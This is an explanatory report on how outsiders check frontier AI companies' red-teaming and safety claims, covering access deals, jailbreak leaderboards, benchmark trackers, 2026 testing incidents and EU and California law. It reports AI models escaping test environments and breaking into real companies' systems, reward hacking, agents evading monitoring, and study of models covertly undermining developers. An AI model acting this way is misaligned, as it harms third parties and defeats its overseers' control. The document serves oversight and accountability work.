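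METR tried a broader approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Testing only released products would have missed any model kept for staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Every outside evaluator could include a similar statement without revealing secrets.

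Reviewing a company's argument is easier than building an independent one, but more limited. METR can notice that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence, or ask for a missing document if it knows the document exists. It may not learn of a failed test that nobody mentions, which is why access to ordinary employees matters so much in the later disputes.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues use "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Despite the similar abbreviation, these measure something different from the access levels (AL). A team with white-box access to one model would score well for access but could still offer little assurance about the company if it knew nothing about how managers respond to bad results.

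| Level | What auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly assess one system | The best current practice, and a suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
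| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it retested its model after fixing every serious flaw. An AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's description of the retests and try a few attacks. An AAL-2 auditor would want to see the test records and talk to the people who did the work. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had invented the records or hidden a second set.

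Brundage and colleagues judge that AI companies' practice reaches AAL-1 at most, meaning that even the best outside tests of the time depended heavily on trusting the company. An AAL-2 audit would include how a company makes safety decisions and protects its models, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

Some caution is reasonable because the paper's dozens of contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain influence if audits became normal. The paper also states that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Still, it places current practice at the bottom of the scale, which is unflattering to the evaluators, who did much of that work.

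Brundage and colleagues also want an audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when they no longer hold. For the email assistant, a new model or a new connection to a customer's bank could invalidate the audit. They suggest periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change daily.

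### Who pays for the tests?

OpenAI set out its approach to outside assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing power, and never ties compensation to a favourable result. That rule prevents the most direct pressure to report good results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable.

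METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small consultancy. But METR would still have trouble doing its work without access, which only the companies can provide.

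Anthropic is trying different ways of funding outside evaluation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that it pays directly for work by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has talked to METR about work that METR would fund itself. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, which is a better arrangement because the evaluator would not depend on keeping one company satisfied.

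### How government institutes get access

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded, so they do not need fees from the companies they test, but they still need to be invited. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for a customer, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two new security flaws, which they initially thought attackers could not use. They then combined the flaws with another kind of attack and took over the agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

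The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it internal policy documents, prototypes and versions of its models with some protections removed, and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. The two teams met weekly, and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain a model. This was much more like ongoing technical cooperation than an inspection, which probably helped the institute find more. But this is OpenAI's account, relayed by TMCnet, and cooperating with a developer does not amount to publicly assessing its product.

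Voluntary access can also stop. In 2026 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release but not its successor, Mythos 5.1. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected US organisations, so the restriction alone does not explain why the institute tested one model and not the other. The institute was again one of the testers for Mythos 5.2 in November. A company may have a good reason to leave a government tester out of one release, but under a voluntary agreement the tester cannot insist on taking part.

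Even when a government institute takes part in testing, the public may learn the results from the developer. For example, OpenAI covered the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra in its own system card.

### METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and another AI safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, tried out a deeper arrangement at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for unwanted behaviour. CNA reported the terms of the arrangement in October.

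| Term | What they agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some technical staff |
| Supervision | OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site |
| Equipment | OpenAI supplied the devices, which never left the building |
| Version tested | The monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21 |
| Report to OpenAI | 61 pages |
| Report to the public | A broad summary |
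| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed |
| Fixes | OpenAI reported that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this |

In three weeks, two researchers found several new weaknesses, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring or security restrictions. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see internal systems, because nobody could have done the same work through a chat window.

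The arrangement was less useful to the public. The summary appeared more than ten weeks after the exercise ended, and readers cannot compare it with the 61 pages that OpenAI received. They also have to trust OpenAI about the fixes. A day or two of retesting would have shown whether these worked, at least for the attacks in the report. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so some of the findings may already have been out of date. The company responded that the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards.

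METR and Redwood accepted these terms for a pilot and expect future evaluations to be more transparent. They said they had not intended the exercise to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which cites CNBC. That is a reasonable defence of the short summary but a weaker one of the rule on redactions, because evaluators can disclose that something is missing without revealing what it was.

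### "Employee-like" access: Anthropic's pledge

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike testers who receive a model for a week, these evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk directly to employees. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying they could also "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". This would let them check the kind of red-teaming promise that outsiders have struggled to score.

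Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator that month, but had not yet decided what Faculty's staff could see or how they would report. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

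Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar rights to the second tier |

METR can therefore publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes. If Anthropic deletes something, METR can explain what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the deletion, without revealing the information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on AI safety. These terms are much stronger than those of the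 OpenAI pilot and seem to meet a good part of the description of AAL-2.

Readers need to know an evaluator's tier to interpret its published review. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. If the review is favourable, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has indicated that it may widen SecureBio's rights after this review.

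Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is useful for describing METR's day-to-day work. But unlike a bank, which cannot choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from choosing someone else next year.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described their access as "deep" and said that, depending on the assessment, it could include partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

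The terms quoted and described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* differ considerably. A dash marks a detail missing from that account.

| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
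| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | – | – |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

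Apollo's assessment comes closest to checking a red-teaming claim. It will examine four claims, including that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not get the models to undermine their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also limit access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. According to the Russian site The Geek, the project still had no public start date in mid-November.

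METR's task is narrower than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, that METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI, the company it is assessing, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to the report, Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour. Its technical work for OpenAI may be excellent, but it looks more like consultancy than outside scrutiny.

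### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

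If a red-teamer at OpenAI thought her manager had ignored a serious finding, she could write to the evaluators, but they would have to tell the company before discussing it properly. She might well keep quiet as a result. If she did speak, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. This rule has some value, because employees can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether the evidence most likely to surprise the company is published.

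thezvi makes a more basic criticism, that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is glad that the programme exists and approves of the evaluators, but doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom he quotes, remembered outsiders negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. Balesni had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have personal reasons to be critical, but he was also in a good position to see the negotiations.

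OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. The reply is partly fair, since reaching four agreements in about two months is quick. But Altman himself used the phrase "employee-like access", and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know that this would include Slack, which its employees use.

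### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Companies have good reason to worry about confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues explain that detailed grey-box outputs can help someone work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who visits several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another, and someone with access to a model without safeguards could misuse it. Evaluators can also be victims of theft. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

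In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. The testers' own settings and controls had contributed to the incidents. Outsiders who receive a powerful model with lowered safeguards therefore need strong security of their own, which may be expensive for a small nonprofit.

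Companies and evaluators disagree most about publication. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published, two people told Reuters in a story The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

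Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by newer evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the terms of the METR and Redwood pilot that summer.

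The companies and evaluators also discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Supervision may protect secrets, but a nervous employee is less likely to speak freely in front of a colleague. The ban would be manageable if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and few other groups have comparable experience.

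Evaluators have published their minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Contract terms alone may not provide that protection. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

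METR and Redwood have been unusually frank about the drawbacks of depending on a company for access. Their investigation of the Hugging Face incident began as a planned two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stand by their findings and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they admitted that, while drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

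## What do tests outside company control show?

Anyone can buy access to a released AI model and attack it without its developer's invitation. The tester chooses the attacks, decides what counts as a failure and needs nobody's approval to publish. In the second half of 2026, two organisations tested several companies' models this way and published the results side by side.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

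FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four companies' flagship models as of the week of July 13. The researchers built 1,500 attacks, mostly from already public methods, and tried all of them on every model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

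The team counted only reusable attacks. It wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area and stopped testing it in any area where it worked on fewer than four.

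| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. xAI had made some progress in biology, where the attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

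The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could expect to spend on queries to find one universal jailbreak. It depends on the price of a query, how often attacks work, and how much the successful attacks differ, because variations on one trick expose fewer weaknesses than separate tricks do. Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a way to compare models. An attacker without the tools might pay much more.

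For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost is only a statistical lower limit, because the team found no attack that worked. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed random attacks are still compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. The team drew these attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of those could still work on either model, though many would be near-copies of each other. FAR.AI also didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test does not make a model secure.

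### How far to trust the ranking

GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the model had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Timm and colleagues argue that these misses do not affect the ranking, because the judge misses about as many jailbreaks on one model as on another. But they could measure the miss rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks. Finding none makes it unlikely that the judge overlooked hundreds of jailbreaks on the newer Claude and GPT models, but it does not show that the judge is equally good at spotting them there.

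FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the technical report. It describes the tests as run under "identical conditions", although the maximum answer length ranged from 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) for Gemini to 128,000 for Claude and GPT. The limit probably made little difference, because it may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. The post also claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one.

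FAR.AI has also worked with companies it ranks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists it among the outside testers that developers invited to test models before release. According to FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. Those two companies later ranked highest on its leaderboard.

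A likely explanation for the gap of 448 to zero is that OpenAI and Anthropic had already strengthened their models against the kind of attack FAR.AI uses. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Favouritism is a less likely explanation because the gap is so large and every model faced the same attacks. A different group with different methods might still find a smaller gap.

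### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which the company developed with Nvidia. They cover misuse, the strength of safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. iAfrica, relaying TechCrunch, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%.

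The ranking changes for prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with a failure rate of 94.3%. This result would matter most to a customer choosing an agent to read email, while reward hacking might matter more to one choosing an agent to write and test software. According to iAfrica, models' protections against chemical and biological misuse also weakened when attackers kept trying.

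Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also tests models privately for the AI industry. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian-language profile, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so alarming test results could increase its sales.

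The results do not look bought. Nvidia helped to build most of the benchmarks, yet its model came last for prompt injection, and two of Gray Swan's clients scored very poorly on reward hacking. OpenAI's first place deserves more caution because of Kolter's position, and would be more convincing if a group without ties to OpenAI reproduced it.

Companies can also prepare for these tests. Gray Swan (2026) announced in May that developers use its benchmarks in their own safety testing before release. This is sensible, but it makes a high score on those benchmarks weaker evidence than a high score on a test the developers haven't used.

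### Do outside results contradict the companies' own?

Google reported that, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.7% of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon and in none on Gemini 4 Carbon. The success rates on the tracker are higher, at 2.3% against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, but there the attacker gets up to 15 attacks.

The figures for Carbon can both be right. If the attacks are independent, a 2.5% chance of success within 15 attacks means about 0.17% per attack. Google would have needed roughly 1,800 attempts without a success to rule out a rate that low. Argon's figures differ in the opposite direction. A rate of 0.7% per attack should give about a 10% chance of success within 15 attacks, not 2.3%. The two tests therefore probably used different attacks or scoring rules, or the tracker's 15 attacks were too similar to count as independent.

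The tracker gives less support to Google's suggestion that Carbon is safer than Argon, because the two models' results there are nearly the same. This does not disprove Google's result, but a customer should see the improvement in a second test before paying extra for it.

GPT-5.6 shows the opposite pattern, with an outside result more favorable than the company's own. OpenAI reported that fewer than 23% of the strongest attacks by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, worked against GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure different dangers. GPT-Red tries to hijack a model through what it reads, and adjusts its attacks as it goes. FAR.AI used fixed attacks to test whether a user could get help with weapons or hacking, and ignored any attack that did not work on most requests. If OpenAI quoted only FAR.AI's result, customers might wrongly conclude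 that GPT-5.6 was safe to let handle their email unsupervised.

FAR.AI complains that companies usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which can show progress but not whether the model is secure. Running the same test on different companies' models fills that gap, provided readers check which danger the test covers.

### What a test of the released product misses

FAR.AI and Gray Swan can test only systems they can access. If a company fixes a serious fault before release, later outside tests will not show that the fault existed. For example, an outsider who bought access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November could not have discovered that, with its classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Outsiders also cannot attack GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, or models that companies use only internally.

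A good outside result therefore does not prove that a company's red-teamers did their job, because the model might have been robust without them. A bad result reveals more, although FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 do not prove that xAI skipped its red-teaming, since xAI may have found the same weaknesses and released the model anyway. A competent team should find a weakness that costs $58 to discover, so either xAI's testers missed something they should have caught, or the company knew about it and did not fix it in time.

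Companies also change their safeguards after release. FAR.AI gave them an unredacted report before publication, partly to help them improve their defences, and they may have fixed some of the weaknesses soon afterwards. A leaderboard therefore needs frequent updates, and the July ranking is a poor guide to the models the same companies were selling by December.

### The testing accidents of 2026

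In 2026, models from four companies got into other organisations' real systems during tests, and the disclosures revealed details about testing before release that the public would not otherwise have seen. A dash means that the accounts below do not give a date.

| Company | When it happened | When the public learned | What the disclosure added about the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (RubyGems, a service for programmers) | May | By mid-September | OpenAI's agents had broken into a real service before the Hugging Face breach |
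| Google | May | September 18 | An outside firm, Irregular, was testing Gemini's hacking skills, with an unintended connection to the internet |
| Anthropic | April to July | July 30 | Claude could reach the internet from or through an outside firm's test environment |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | July 21 | Models had broken out of an isolated environment during safety testing |
| Meta | — | By mid-September | Irregular was also testing Meta's models |

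Anthropic found the three cases when it reviewed transcripts of earlier tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates are less certain than the rest because they come from an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

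If the OECD's dates are right, the earliest of these break-ins went unreported for about three months or more. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but someone had to read them to find it. A company can run many tests and still miss an important result, so it makes sense to ask how much of the output anyone reviewed.

Google's disclosure was slower and less voluntary. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular had asked a Gemini model to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model used basic methods to get into three real companies' systems. Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

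Google told the Journal that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It also did not see them as a sign of misalignment, because the model had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Google had told the affected companies, which was the most urgent duty. But its reasoning would keep almost every near miss from the public, and near misses are some of the best evidence of whether a testing programme is under control. Google also had an obvious occasion to disclose the break-ins sooner, because Anthropic had asked other developers on July 30 to do similar reviews.

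Engadget reports that Irregular was working with all four companies. A mistake by one contractor could therefore affect much of the industry's testing. Irregular said the Gemini model was never supposed to get online. But a source told Sabin that the evaluations typically had internet access, and that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, a company could have sincerely described its tests as safely contained while its contractor ran them under different assumptions.

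The accidents are also strong evidence that serious testing took place, which counts in the companies' favour. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face breach that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during testing, before a model reaches any customer. The public can learn about that behaviour only if the company, its contractor or a victim discloses it.

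### Public competitions and bug bounties

Public competitions let far more people attack a model than a company could invite for in-house testing. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which participants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) against 22 models. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success.

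Another competition tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make an agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. Gray Swan reported more than 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models over three weeks. Requiring concealment made the test harder for attackers but more realistic, since a user who sees the damage can stop using the agent.

Public red-teaming competitions are only partly outside company control. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who used a large public competition to study attacks on AI models, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as the UK and US government institutes. Gray Swan kept the models' names secret during its 2025 event. Anonymity stops contestants from targeting a company they dislike, but readers cannot use an anonymous result to check a particular company's claim.

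One advantage of company involvement is that contestants may get to attack models before release. Forbes describes Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, who entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year. He earned $10,000, or at most about $10 per challenge. He began largely because he found it funny to watch models fail.

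Bug bounties, one of the options in the 2023 White House commitments, pay outsiders for reporting flaws to a company. A bounty can keep running after release, when new attacks appear and the company may have disbanded its original red team. But the company usually decides which flaws qualify and how much to pay for them.

An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the model is very robust, or that the prize was too small to attract skilled attackers. A company that wants credit for an unclaimed prize should publish how many people tried, how much they could have won and what they were allowed to attack.

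### Protecting researchers who report flaws

A company may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, so an uninvited researcher who reports a jailbreak may also be admitting that she broke the company's terms of use. Invited researchers largely avoid this risk. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report these flaws, although companies can usually fix them once they know. They want AI companies to adopt the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity developed decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from such a system, as would a student who finds a flaw and cannot afford a lawyer.

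One proposed protection is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. This promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems a test affects, so full protection would need a change in the law.

Because a criminal could pose as a researcher, a safe harbour would have to separate the two by conduct, for instance by requiring researchers to avoid harming real people, report flaws promptly and withhold working attacks from the public. FAR.AI's handling of its leaderboard is a reasonable model. It warned the companies before publishing, removed operational details from the public report, and offers the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Terms of use are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, so without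 a safe harbour they mainly discourage people who would report flaws.

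## What happens if a red-teaming claim is false?

Outsiders can attack a released model and show that it is weak, but they can't make the company hand over the records that would show whether its red-teaming claim was true. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand those records. Since August 2025, the European Union has required the developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what such developers must publish about safety.

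A company that makes a false red-teaming claim may have done no red-teaming, done less than it claimed, or tested thoroughly and hidden what the testers found. EU law deals directly with a failure to test. The three state laws deal mainly with a company's plans and statements, so a company that never red-teamed a model, and never promised or claimed to, may have broken none of them.

### The EU's duty to test

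Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A company that tests such a model but keeps no records therefore also breaks the law.

The article does not specify who must do the testing. *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, allows either internal or independent external testing and calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market. Neither text specifies how many testers or hours are required. A company could comply using only its own staff, though it would struggle to defend a few hours of testing as state of the art.

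The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but until a harmonised European standard exists, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet Article 55. Other companies have to satisfy the Commission in another way. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, so CSET slightly overstates the benefit of signing the code when it uses that term.

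Signatories to the code must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The outsiders should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside assessment if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. While the code was still a draft, the think tank interface had argued for a single exemption, for companies that found nobody qualified in a four-week search. The exemption for comparably safe models saves work on small updates, but it means a regulator also needs to check the comparison.

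### What the EU regulator sees, and what it can fine

Signatories to the Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It includes risk analysis, external evaluations and a description of the model's behaviour, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop or test other models.

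Most of the information that officials obtain stays private. Article 55 puts it, including trade secrets, under confidentiality rules, and the code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could keep an embarrassing finding from its customers without breaking Article 55, provided it told the AI Office. Confidentiality protects sensitive details, but the public has to trust officials to read the reports and act on them.

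Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it can punish carelessness as well as lying. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. But Article 55 does not prohibit false statements in press releases. A customer misled by one would have to rely on the EU's separate rules on unfair commercial practices.

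### California: companies must follow their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Its main disclosure rules, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, do not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing.

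The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the review of those assessments before release. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company could probably comply by writing that it considers outside testing case by case.

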